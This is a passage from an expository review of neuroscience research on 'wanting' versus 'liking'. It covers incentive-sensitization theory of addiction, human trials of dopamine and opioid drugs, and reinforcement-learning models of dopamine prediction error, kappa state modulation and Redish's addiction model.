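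If the lever's pull had been a stored summary of what followed the lever in the past, the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats had tasted the salt as good, and then gradually become more appealing. Habit doesn't explain the pull either, because the rats had only practiced getting away from this lever. Robinson and Berridge allow that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a lever as something to approach. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the lever that signaled nothing gained no appeal.

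The rats may not have worked out that salt would now taste good. In some earlier experiments, rats newly short of sodium failed to choose an action that used to earn salt until they had tasted it in that state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that these rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive cue, the lever. On their account, the lever calls up a memory of the salty sensation, and the rat's present state makes that sensation attractive without the rat calculating its worth. People may be similar. Berridge notes that someone short of sodium for the first time may feel slightly ill without thinking of salt, and then want handfuls of it when they come across some. The cue explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

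Wanting and liking for salt seem to have changed together in the salt experiment, so it does not separate the two. More than 80 percent of the rats made liking movements toward the end of the lever's presentation, before they had tasted any salt in the new state. In a separate group of rats, the lever and the salt appetite together produced the greatest increase in cell activity in the front half of the accumbens's medial shell, which contains a hedonic hotspot. The experiment does separate present wanting from past liking, and it challenges any theory in which a cue has only the value learned from experience.

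### Incentive-sensitization theory

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction is mainly a disorder of wanting. Repeated, intermittent drug use makes some people's dopamine systems lastingly over-reactive, a change called sensitization. In their theory, because dopamine is involved in wanting, drug cues should exert a growing pull on these people, even if their enjoyment of the drug stays the same or declines.

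Robinson and Berridge emphasize that a sensitized system overreacts to drug cues rather than being overactive all the time, and that it does so mainly in settings where the person expects to be able to use the drug. Flight attendants who smoke, for instance, typically feel no urge on a long flight until it is nearly over. Stress or excitement can strengthen the reaction to a cue further, which may be why the urge sometimes surprises people who thought they had recovered.

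The theory covers only part of drug use. About 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4 percent of those prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem with them. Many people who use drugs heavily in their twenties later stop on their own. Robinson and Berridge think many of these people never became strongly sensitized and used drugs for pleasure, for company or to feel less anxious.

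#### Withdrawal

For most of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to escape withdrawal. Opponent-process theory, a more exact version of this explanation, holds that the drug triggers a pleasant process, which the brain counteracts with an unpleasant one. With repeated use, the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer, so the drug gives less pleasure while it acts and leaves more distress when it wears off.

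Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but they deny that this is the main cause of addiction. Their reasons are that cocaine is addictive even though withdrawal from it may be fairly mild and short, and that people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. If escaping distress were the whole explanation, getting someone safely through withdrawal should cure them.

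Defenders of the withdrawal theory attribute the distress of withdrawal to a stress chemical, corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). Yet CRF can also raise wanting. In *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, rats given CRF in the nucleus accumbens roughly doubled their lever pressing each time a sugar cue sounded, then returned to their earlier rate about a minute later. A lasting bad mood should have affected their pressing between cues too. Other rats do not avoid CRF stimulation of this region, and some seek it out.

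If stress and withdrawal also increase wanting, as this reply holds, a relapse during withdrawal fits both theories equally well. Only relapses without distress can distinguish the two theories, and those favor Robinson and Berridge's.

#### Habit

Many modern habit theorists count an action as a habit if the animal keeps doing it after the reward has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge object that this definition only states what a habit lacks. An animal might also persist because it wants the reward intensely, as the rats with the shock rod did. Those rats climbed over an unfamiliar obstacle, which is hard to explain as an automatic response. People with addictions similarly have to find money, locate a seller and negotiate, often in new circumstances each day.

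The neuroscientist Barry Everitt and colleagues try to explain the compulsive side of addiction by proposing that addictive habits have a "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge reply that if this quality is a motivation, then the motivation, rather than the habit, explains the compulsion. Trevor Robbins, another habit theorist, suggests that it may not be a motivation, and compares it to the urges of Tourette's syndrome. Robinson and Berridge doubt that anyone experiences seeking a drug as an involuntary tic. They are probably right about the search for the drug, but habit still explains Guthrie's cigarette well.

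#### Whether urges explain relapse

Another objection is that people sometimes relapse without feeling the strong urge that addiction researchers usually call craving. Robinson and Berridge answer that felt urges do predict relapse in general. They cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit rise in measures of urges and reactions to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. They suggest that unfelt wanting may drive drug use when there is no felt urge, as with the cocaine users who thought they were choosing a placebo.

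The suggestion that people can want a drug without noticing is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then account for relapses both with and without a felt urge. Researchers therefore need a measure of wanting that does not depend on what people report. One candidate is how strongly drug cues capture a person's attention. In one study of heroin users, those whose attention was more strongly drawn to heroin cues were more likely to relapse within three months.

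#### Opioids

Some researchers accept the incentive-sensitization theory for stimulants such as cocaine but argue that people can become addicted to opioids without much help from dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that the theory can also account for opioid addiction. Part of their reasoning, given in their earlier review, is that opioids raise dopamine indirectly by quieting the cells that normally inhibit dopamine cells. They also acknowledge in that review that opioid drugs may differ considerably in how much they raise dopamine this way.

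#### Compulsion and choice

Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction involves a "motivational compulsion", in which very strong wanting distorts the choice itself. Some theorists hold instead that taking drugs is always a choice like any other. Robinson and Berridge agree with them that addiction is not compulsion in Aristotle's sense, where the person contributes nothing to the act, as when a wind carries someone off. Addicted people often resist, respond to threats and rewards, and pick their moments.

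A person who resists such wanting nearly every time can still eventually lapse. Suppose the man who passed his old corner has a 99 percent chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others. His chance of resisting 100 urges in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

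## Whether wanting and liking come apart in people

Unlike rats, people can say how much they enjoy a reward, so a drug trial in people can compare those reports with how hard they work for the reward. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial designed to resemble the animal experiments. The researchers gave people real food and touch instead of money or pictures, and recorded effort, ratings and facial reactions in the same session.

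### Chocolate milk and caresses

The 131 volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 35. One group took 400 milligrams of amisulpride, which blocks two types of dopamine receptor. Another took 50 milligrams of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and a third took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

The rewards were milk with three strengths of chocolate flavor, and strokes on the forearm at three speeds from an experimenter of the same sex. In each round, volunteers saw on a screen whether they could get their favorite or second favorite reward, and rated how much they wanted it. They then squeezed a handgrip, and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to get that reward instead of their least favorite. Afterwards they rated how much they liked what they got. Electrodes recorded activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows into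 a frown and the one that pulls the mouth into a smile.

If people are like rats, amisulpride should reduce their effort but not change their reaction to the reward. Naltrexone should reduce both, because opioids increase wanting as well as liking.

| | Placebo | Amisulpride | Naltrexone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force for food (% of maximum) | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Force for touch (% of maximum) | 76.1 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
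| Slope of smiling against rated liking | +5.7 | +0.6 | −7.9 |

Both drugs reduced effort for food but not reliably for touch. Muscle weakness probably doesn't explain this, since the groups had about the same maximum grip strength and the amisulpride group squeezed as hard for touch as the placebo group did. Both drugs also made people frown more when a food reward was announced on screen, which Korb and colleagues interpret as a sign that they anticipated less pleasure.

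Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting or liking. Volunteers rated their liking for their favorite reward about three points above their second favorite, so the scale could detect differences in liking. The best estimate is that naltrexone raised liking by a quarter of a point, with a plausible range from a 0.7-point decrease to a 1.2-point increase. Naltrexone is therefore unlikely to have greatly reduced reported pleasure, though the trial could have missed a small reduction.

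The evidence for the opioid half of the prediction comes from people's smiles. People on placebo smiled more at the rewards they rated higher, and people on naltrexone smiled less at them. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value for this difference among the groups was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A separate Bayesian analysis did support a difference between naltrexone and placebo.

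Even if that difference is real, it does not show that the two drugs affect smiling differently. The slope for amisulpride was almost flat and did not differ significantly from the slope for placebo or for naltrexone. The smiling muscle can also tighten at something very unpleasant, so the naltrexone group may have been grimacing at the rewards they liked least. Korb and colleagues think this unlikely because they used only pleasant rewards. However, the volunteers rated their least favorite slightly below zero on average. Such mild dislike may not be enough to cause a grimace.

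Massaccesi, Korb and colleagues, in *Effects of dopamine and opioid receptor antagonism on the neural processing* (2024), repeated the experiment with 89 people in a brain scanner. This time neither drug changed effort or ratings. Naltrexone did lower activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex while people consumed the rewards they valued most, but they did not report enjoying those rewards less. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in effort, but the drop in the first trial now looks less certain.

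The dose of amisulpride is another reason not to conclude too much from the failures to find an effect. The drug can increase dopamine signaling at doses below about 300 milligrams, and 400 milligrams is at the bottom of the range that reduces it.

### What a rating of wanting measures

The same two drugs gave a different result when the rewards were household goods. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021) showed 116 people pictures of everyday items, such as candles and batteries, and asked how much they wanted or liked each one. The participants rated the items before and after a game in which they won half of the items to take home. On a ten-point scale, the average wanting rating was 4.5 with naltrexone and 4.9 with placebo. The average liking rating was 5.2 in both groups. Amisulpride had no clear effect on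 either rating.

This is nearly the reverse of what you would expect if dopamine drove wanting and opioids drove liking. But it is not strong evidence against an opioid role in liking, because people in the scanner were rating how much they liked an object in a picture, such as a candle, rather than reacting to a reward as they received it.

Massaccesi, Willeit and colleagues (2022), in *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, tried increasing opioid activity instead. They gave 80 women either 10 milligrams of morphine or a placebo, then had them do a mock job interview and count backward by 17s in front of two evaluators. The women then did a version of Korb's task with touch as the only reward. Those on morphine gave higher wanting ratings to the slowest and most pleasant stroke. Morphine did not significantly change their liking ratings,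 the force they used or their facial reactions.

The morphine also suppressed the stress hormone cortisol, and the women who took it reported more anger after the interview. They may have wanted to be stroked because they felt worse, so the result is weak evidence of how opioids directly affect wanting. The measure of force may also have been too crude, because the women on placebo did not squeeze significantly harder for the better stroke.

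In Korb's trial the drugs changed effort but not wanting ratings, while morphine changed the ratings but not effort. Massaccesi and colleagues think this is because the ratings measure desire, which depends on expected pleasure, rather than wanting. They cite a study in which heavier smokers reported more wanting and more expected pleasure when they saw smoking cues, but no more pleasure from the cigarette itself.

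This is a sensible reading, but a theory is hard to refute if a change in either measure counts as support. Researchers should choose their measure of wanting beforehand. Effort is the better choice for comparing people with rats.

### Music and dopamine

The strongest human evidence that dopamine contributes to pleasure comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) tested each of 27 people three times, once on levodopa (which the body turns into dopamine), once on risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and once on a placebo.

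*Dopamine modulates reward experiences elicited by music*, a summary from the University of Barcelona's Institute of Neuroscience, describes the sessions. People listened to their own favorite songs and to ten others by performers such as Katy Perry and Taylor Swift. They rated their pleasure during each song and again for the song as a whole, and said how much of their own money they would pay for it. Levodopa increased their pleasure and motivation, and risperidone reduced both. Risperidone also made it harder to experience chills, the shivers that often come at the best moments of a song.

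Ferreri says the results challenge the animal evidence, and they appear to. Each person served as their own control, and reported pleasure rose with levodopa and fell with risperidone. Some supporting measurements are less specific. The skin's electrical response changed in the same directions, but it tracks arousal, and the drugs had the same effect on it when people played for money. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, but that cannot explain why levodopa made the music more enjoyable.

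Berridge's best reply is probably that levodopa might have strengthened the listeners' anticipation, which they might have included in their ratings. Milk reaches the tongue at a definite moment, but a listener enjoys the verse of a favorite song while waiting for the chorus. This explanation would be consistent with the claim that dopamine does not produce liking. But if anticipation is itself enjoyable, dopamine still contributes to what people ordinarily call pleasure, just not to the part Berridge calls liking.

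Opioids seem to matter for music as well. In *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (Mallik, Chanda and Levitin, 2017), naltrexone weakened both the positive and the negative emotions people felt in response to music, so the drug may dampen emotion in general. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025) used brain scans to show that music people enjoyed changed opioid activity in several reward regions. The chills people had while listening correlated with the opioid measure in the nucleus accumbens. This doesn't establish cause, but it makes it unlikely that musical pleasure depends on dopamine alone.

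### Longer treatment

A single dose may be too brief a test. Two recent trials changed dopamine signaling for longer. In *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025) gave 25 healthy people amisulpride for one week and a placebo for another. On amisulpride, their total score rose on a clinical scale of lost motivation, lost pleasure and reduced expression.

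The abstract lists hedonic experience among the things the drug impaired, but scores did not change significantly on the parts of the scale for loss of pleasure (p = 0.35) or loss of drive (p = 0.18). The clear increases were in blunted emotional expression and sparse speech. People whose total score rose more also tended to move more stiffly and slowly. The trial is therefore poor evidence that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure. It also raises a problem for measuring liking from faces, because a dopamine blocker might make someone's face less expressive without reducing their enjoyment.

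In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, Ventorp, Asp and colleagues (2026) instead tested a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors. They analyzed 82 patients with depression or a related disorder who had lost much of their capacity for pleasure. For nine weeks, the patients took either pramipexole or a placebo alongside their usual medication. Scores on a questionnaire about lost pleasure fell by 6.5 points with pramipexole and 2.4 points with placebo, a medium-sized difference. Apathy also improved.

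This result is good news for patients, but it does not settle whether dopamine increases liking. People answer the questionnaire by saying whether they would enjoy things such as a favorite meal, so someone who has regained interest in food could score better even if the food tastes no better to them. Many patients could also have guessed which pill they were taking, because 60 percent of those on pramipexole felt nauseous, compared with 14 percent on placebo.

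One side effect looks much more like wanting. After three weeks, 26 percent of the patients on pramipexole reported difficulty controlling their buying, compared with 5 percent on placebo, though the difference had disappeared by week six. Similar drugs cause compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behavior in some people with Parkinson's disease, often without a matching increase in enjoyment.

### Rolls's objection

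The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are separate in normal life. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023), he uses "motivation" for the state of working for a reward and "emotion" for the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. He argues that the same genes and brain systems set the reward's value in both states, so wanting something and liking it are two aspects of one reward value.

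Rolls restated the theory in 2025 in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which relies heavily on experiments with meals. As people ate one food until they were full, their ratings of its pleasantness fell to zero or slightly below, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex also fell. When the experimenters unexpectedly offered a different food, people found it pleasant and ate more. If hunger makes food pleasant and people eat because it is pleasant, a separate system for wanting seems unnecessary.

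Berridge can accept all of these results. In his account, too, hunger makes food both more attractive and more enjoyable, so wanting and liking should rise and fall together over a meal. But two things with a shared cause can still be changed separately, and the drug experiments try to change one without the other. Rolls accepts that some have succeeded, though he treats them as exceptions. He cites human trials in which dopamine blockers, or diets that lower dopamine, reduced people's wish for more of a food or drug without reducing their ratings of its pleasantness.

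Rolls's definitions also make it hard to express the separation between wanting and liking. He defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. The electrified rod in Warlow's experiment would then count as a reward, although nothing suggests that the rats liked it.

The remaining disagreement is about how often wanting and liking separate in people who have not taken a drug. Stress may separate them in everyday life. In an earlier experiment by Massaccesi's group, stress made people want a caress more but did not significantly increase how much they liked it. Their liking ratings did rise somewhat, though, so this is weak evidence, and Rolls may well be right about ordinary meals.

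### How far the human evidence goes

It is fairly well established that people's pursuit of a reward can change without a matching change in their pleasure. The evidence includes the trials that Rolls himself accepts and *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance* (Hahn, Molla and colleagues, 2025), in which 96 adults took methamphetamine and a placebo on separate days. The drug's effect on how hard they worked for rewards was unrelated to how good it made them feel. But they rated the drug and their mood, not their enjoyment of what they won.

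Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, also reduces effort. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (2026) describes patients who choose easier options and grip less hard for a reward when they are off their medication. In one group with early Parkinson's, the shortfall in grip was largest when the reward was small, which weak muscles alone would not explain.

It is reasonable to claim that dopamine plays no part in the pleasure people take in food. These findings do not show that this is true of all human pleasure, and the music study is evidence against it.

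There is much less evidence for the opposite case, in which pleasure changes but pursuit does not. Naltrexone may have reduced smiling in Korb's trial, but it also reduced the same people's effort for food. With household goods, it lowered only the wanting ratings. Trials that use money may not be able to test for this separation. In *Opioidergic modulation of monetary incentive delay fMRI responses* (2025), neither the opioid fentanyl nor the opioid blocker naloxone changed the brain's response to winning money, and the researchers suspect that small cash prizes do not engage the opioid system.

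The failure to find this separation in people is only weak evidence that it does not exist. Experimenters could separate the two effects of opioids in rats because they injected the drug at one tiny site at a time. A pill reaches opioid receptors all over the brain, so it would probably change wanting and liking together even if human brains have the same hotspots.

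## Learned value and prediction error as models of wanting

Dopamine is more firmly linked to pursuit than to pleasure, at least for food, but the drug experiments reveal little about what dopamine cells do from one second to the next. Recordings from single cells in monkeys show this activity, and they persuaded many neuroscientists that the cells signal the prediction error, δ. This is the gap between what a step brings and what the learner had predicted. If that is right, a cue's attraction might simply be the value the learner has stored for it.

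### How the burst moved from the juice to the light

In Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the cells responded to the light and no longer to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing dropped well below its usual rate at the moment the juice should have come. The drop came more than a second after the light, with no new sight or sound to trigger it, so it must have depended on a stored expectation of when juice was due.

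Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that temporal-difference learning produces the same pattern. A burst of firing corresponds to a positive prediction error δ, unchanged firing to a δ of zero, and a drop in firing to a negative δ. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had set out the full theory a year earlier in *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning*.

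The cells carry little information about what the reward is. They fire in much the same way to a piece of apple and a drop of juice, and different cells respond similarly. Schultz and colleagues therefore treat the cells' output as a single number sent to large parts of the brain. They warn that an animal that learned only from this number might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

### The juice example

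A small calculation shows how the burst moves. Each trial has a cue, then a delay, then juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, so the learner corrects each estimate by half the error. There is no discounting, and all values start at zero. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the period before it keeps a value of zero.

On the first trial, the error δ is zero until the juice arrives, when it is 1 − 0 = 1, and the delay's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the cue to the delay produces an error of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the cue's value to 0.25. When the juice arrives, the delay's value is already 0.5, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the delay's value rises to 0.75. After the third trial, the cue's value is 0.5 and the delay's is 0.875.

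| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error at the juice | Cue's value afterward | Delay's value afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After long training, if the juice doesn't come, the error at the moment it was due is 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the drop in firing of the monkeys' cells.

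The juice has a value of 1 on every trial, but the prediction error when it arrives falls to 0.25 by the third trial and eventually to zero. If this error were liking, a monkey would enjoy the juice less as it learned to predict it, and a fully trained monkey would not enjoy it at all. Schultz's group did not score the monkeys' facial expressions, but people still enjoy their usual breakfast even though they expect it. The error is also largest at the cue, before the monkey has tasted the juice. This error therefore cannot be the liking of the juice, although surprise may well add to pleasure and some theorists place liking elsewhere in the critic.

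Schultz and colleagues' simulation is more detailed than this one. It has a separate adjustable weight for each moment after the cue, because the learner has to predict both that juice is coming and when. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain tracks such intervals, which matters for the later dispute about the theory.

### Stimulating the cells to create an error

The recordings show that dopamine firing resembles δ, but not that animals learn from it. A better test uses an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts sugar, so the tone's value is 1. The experimenter then presents a light with the tone and gives the same amount of sugar. Because the tone already predicts all of the sugar, δ is zero and the rat learns almost nothing about the light, even though sugar has followed it every time.

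Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, describe a 2013 experiment that created the missing error artificially. The experimenters made dopamine cells fire with light from an optical fiber while rats consumed the fully expected sugar. When the new cue was later presented alone, these rats went to the place where sugar used to arrive. Rats that got the same stimulation between trials learned little about the new cue, so the timing mattered. In a follow-up, stimulating the cells when expected sugar failed to come made rats slower to stop seeking it.

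This is strong evidence that a well-timed burst can cause learning, but weaker evidence that it does so by acting as a prediction error. Rats will work for this stimulation alone, so the burst could have acted as an extra reward, which would also have made the outcome better than the tone predicted.

### Wanting as expected reward

McClure, Daw and Montague proposed in *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003) that Berridge and Robinson's incentive salience is the expected future reward stored in the value estimate, V. On their account, dopamine both trains this estimate and biases the choice of action as it is made. After long training, both roles involve the same number at the cue, because the prediction error when the cue appears is the cue's value minus zero. A cue worth 1 therefore sets off a dopamine burst of size 1.

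They tested the idea on an experiment in which rats ran down an alley for sugar water. Drugs that blocked dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, or quieted the dopamine cells, made the rats run much more slowly. When the experimenters put the same rats at the bottle, they drank a normal amount. McClure and colleagues simulated a rat with five positions, from the start box to the goal, and a reward of 1 at the goal. The simulated rat considers a step, works out the δ it would bring, and takes the step with probability

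P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

where m sets how strongly the error affects choice and b is the amount of dopamine signal that the drug removes. With m at 1, for example, the simulated rat takes a step with a δ of 1 about 73 percent of the time without the drug, and 50 percent of the time if b is 1. It hesitates more often and so takes longer to reach the goal.

The drug also has a slower effect, because the learner subtracts b from the error it learns from. Suppose b is 0.2, one of the values McClure and colleagues used for a low dose, in the fully trained juice example. The juice is exactly as good as predicted, but the error is now −0.2. The delay's value falls from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.85, and levels off at 0.8. The cue's value levels off at 0.6, because the learner subtracts another 0.2 at the earlier step.

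That decline resembles what Wise's group saw under pimozide. In an alley version of their 1978 experiment, drugged rats ran normally on the first day and slowed down during a second day a week later, much like rats that had stopped getting food. Wise's group took such declines as a sign that the food had become less enjoyable. In the simulation, the reward stays at 1 throughout, and the decline comes entirely from what the learner stores. The rats' slowing can therefore be explained without supposing that they enjoyed their food less, though the simulation does not prove that they enjoyed it as much as ever.

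McClure and colleagues acknowledge that their model has trouble explaining drinking. Without further assumptions, the model treats licking as one more action that leads to reward, so a drug that slows running should also slow licking. They suggest assuming that eating and drinking are automatic enough to be unaffected by the drug. They also say that Berridge and Robinson's original theory has the same problem, since it counts consumption as a sign of wanting.

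### A pull that changes without learning

A stored value changes only when the learner registers a prediction error. If the monkey in the juice example drinks its fill just before the fourth trial, the cue's value stays at 0.5 at least until the monkey tastes juice it no longer needs. Real wanting can change faster. Rats newly short of sodium approached the salt lever before tasting any salt in that state, and amphetamine increased the wanting triggered by a sugar cue when there was no sugar to learn from.

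Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues took up this problem in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. They leave the stored value alone and add a factor, κ (kappa), for the state of the body and of the dopamine system when the animal meets the cue. In the multiplying form,

pull of the cue = κ × r + γV(next)

where r is the reward that the cue directly announces. If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary learned value. Fullness lowers κ below 1, while hunger or a sensitized dopamine system raises it above 1. A cue that directly announces juice worth 1, with nothing to follow, has a pull of 0.2 for an animal with κ at 0.2 and a pull of 3 for one with κ at 3. When the animal's state returns to normal the pull returns to 1, because the learned value was never overwritten.

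Multiplying cannot explain the salt lever. If the salt cue has a learned value of −1.3, a κ of 5 makes it −6.5, which is more repulsive than before. Zhang and colleagues therefore have an adding form for cases where something bad becomes good:

pull of the cue = r + log κ + γV(next)

The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the cue's pull becomes about +0.3. They also considered letting κ go negative in the multiplying form, since −1 times −1.3 is also positive. But this would reverse the order of a whole set of tastes, making the most disgusting salt solution the most attractive. They argue that, in practice, the best of a set usually stays the best when the animal's state changes.

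The adjustment also has to be specific to each appetite, so each one needs its own κ. A sodium shortage, for example, should make the salt cue attractive without affecting the sugar cue. A stored value alone cannot support this, because a sugar cue and a water cue can both have a value of 1. The κ model therefore requires some learned memory of which reward each cue predicts, in addition to the value estimate in a simple critic.

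#### Two cues in a row

Berridge's laboratory tested the model by giving rats one cue, then a second, then sugar, to separate quantities that usually coincide. The prediction error should be largest at the first cue, because trained rats expect everything after it. Discounted value should be largest at the sugar. Zhang and colleagues expected wanting to be greatest at the second cue, just before the sugar, and the rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish much more during that cue.

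In the multiplying formula, κ affects only the reward that comes next. With sugar worth 1 and γ at 0.9, the first cue has a pull of 0.9 whatever κ is, and the second has a pull of κ. Raising κ from 1 to 3 should triple the second cue's pull and leave the first cue's pull unchanged.

The researchers gave some rats repeated high doses of amphetamine, waited a month for sensitization to develop, and recorded from cells in the ventral pallidum. Sensitization shifted the cells' firing toward the second cue. A fresh dose of amphetamine did the same, and the two together produced the largest shift. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would need new trials with the sugar before its stored values could change.

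These results support the claim that something besides stored value affects a cue's pull. They test the formula itself less well, because nobody measured κ separately from the wanting it is supposed to explain. The model therefore predicts which cue's pull will change and in which direction, but not by how much.

#### One formula for sugar and salt

Using separate formulas for sugar and salt is inelegant. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, show that multiplying is enough for both if a taste has several attributes, each tied to a different bodily need. In their example, a moderate salt solution is worth 0.5 as a source of sodium and a strong one is worth 1. The strong solution could also leave too much salt in the blood. This risk has a value of −1, and the need to avoid it has a constant weight of 2.

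| Weight of the need for sodium | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 (short of sodium) | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 (very short of sodium) | 1.5 | 1 |

The strong solution goes from disgusting to attractive, and the moderate one remains more attractive throughout. This is tidier than switching formulas. But Smith and Read chose the numbers to produce the right order, and the strong solution overtakes the moderate one once the need for sodium has a weight above 4. That could be a useful prediction, because experimenters could test whether extremely depleted rats come to prefer the stronger salt.

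Programmers can also build a bodily state into an artificial learner. In *Neural Networks with Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) gave a neural network its current needs as an extra input. In one task, the network moved around a grid of four rooms that supplied water, food, sleep and work. The need for each resource grew by one at every step and dropped to zero when the network entered the matching room, which gave a reward equal to the need it met. Alternating between two rooms yields an average reward of 1 per step, while touring all four yields 10/3 if needs can grow large enough. Networks that received their needs as an input learned to visit all four rooms, but only one of the 41 networks trained without that input did.

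The trained network changes its behavior when its needs change, even though its connections stay the same, much as κ changes a cue's pull without changing the stored value. But these networks experienced rising and falling needs throughout training, whereas the rats in the salt experiment had never been short of sodium before. A network trained only with enough sodium would have had no practice responding to a shortage.

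### An error that learning cannot remove

In Zhang and colleagues' model, an addicted person's learned values can be accurate while their wanting is excessive. David Redish had suggested in 2004 that the learned values themselves go wrong. Food produces a positive error only until the learner can predict it. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the user predicts the dose. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modeled this by adding a surge, D, that no prediction can cancel. Leaving out discounting, the rule is

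δ = the larger of [r + V(next) − V(now) + D] and [D]

Redish's simulations used a drug with an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. With the learning rate of 0.5 from the juice example, the value of the state before the drug climbs quickly to about 1, as it would for juice. But δ cannot fall below 0.025, so each further dose adds 0.0125. Eighty more doses raise the value from 1 to 2, although the drug's ordinary reward has not changed. The value keeps rising because of the second bracket. If the learner only added D to the usual error, the value would stop at 1.025, as it would for an ordinary reward of 1.025.

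The model reproduces several features of addiction. At first, the simulated user takes the drug for its ordinary reward and will pass it up for a better one. With experience, the user gives up the drug only for a larger alternative reward, which might explain why vouchers for staying off cocaine work for some people and not others. As costs rose, simulated drug use also fell about half as steeply as the pursuit of natural rewards. The model produces these effects without a sensitized dopamine system, which Robinson and Berridge's theory requires.

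Redish denies that the prediction error, δ, is pleasure, and thinks the value function is closer to wanting than to liking. So in the model, drug use can escalate without the drug becoming more pleasant.

Recordings of dopamine release partly support the model. Keiflin and Janak report that the dopamine response to food fades as rats come to expect it, while cocaine keeps raising dopamine even in well-trained rats. Cues for cocaine also raise dopamine, so trained rats show two increases, one at the cue and one from the drug, as Redish predicted. But the recorded increase from the drug is delayed and long-lasting and does not line up clearly with any particular event, whereas the increase in the model is brief and occurs when the rat receives the drug.

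#### Blocking with cocaine

The model predicts that blocking should not occur with cocaine. Blocking occurs because a fully expected reward produces no error, so a new cue added alongside an old one gains little value. In the model, cocaine always produces an error, so the new cue should gain value. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur. Rats that had already learned one cue for cocaine learned less about a second cue added to it.

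*Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (Marks, Kearns and colleagues, 2010) tested another consequence of the rule. Rats learned to press two levers for a large dose of cocaine, and the researchers then cut the dose on one lever. In Redish's model even a disappointing dose produces a prediction error of at least D, so that lever should have kept gaining value. The rats instead came to prefer the other lever, so evidently they could learn that a dose of cocaine was worse than expected.

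Redish had doubted that values grow without limit, and tried a version in which each dose reduces the effect of dopamine by 1 percent. This keeps all values finite but still conflicts with the blocking result. After 100 doses the surge is still about 37 percent of its original size, and the rat should learn something about a new cue from a positive error of any size. Lucas and Mokri (2009), with colleagues in Tehran, revised the model so that long drug use raises the level of reward that the learner treats as normal. The drug's surge then no longer guarantees a positive error, and the model predicts blocking with cocaine.

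Timing could explain why stimulating dopamine cells prevented blocking with sugar while cocaine did not. The experimenters stimulated the cells just as the rat got its sugar, whereas cocaine raises dopamine for a long time, and the rat may not learn much about any one cue from a prolonged increase. If so, we could keep the idea that dopamine bursts drive learning, but we would have to give up Redish's account of how cocaine exploits them.

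*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) adapts Redish's idea of addiction to the game of Snake, but leaves out the prediction error that learning cannot cancel. The "drug" is a fruit that gives a larger immediate reward but lengthens the snake, which makes the rest of the game harder. Agents that could eat it played worse. They could still learn to predict its reward exactly, so the paper models attraction to an immediate reward that does harm later, not a value that keeps growing.

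### Whether dopamine carries the error at all

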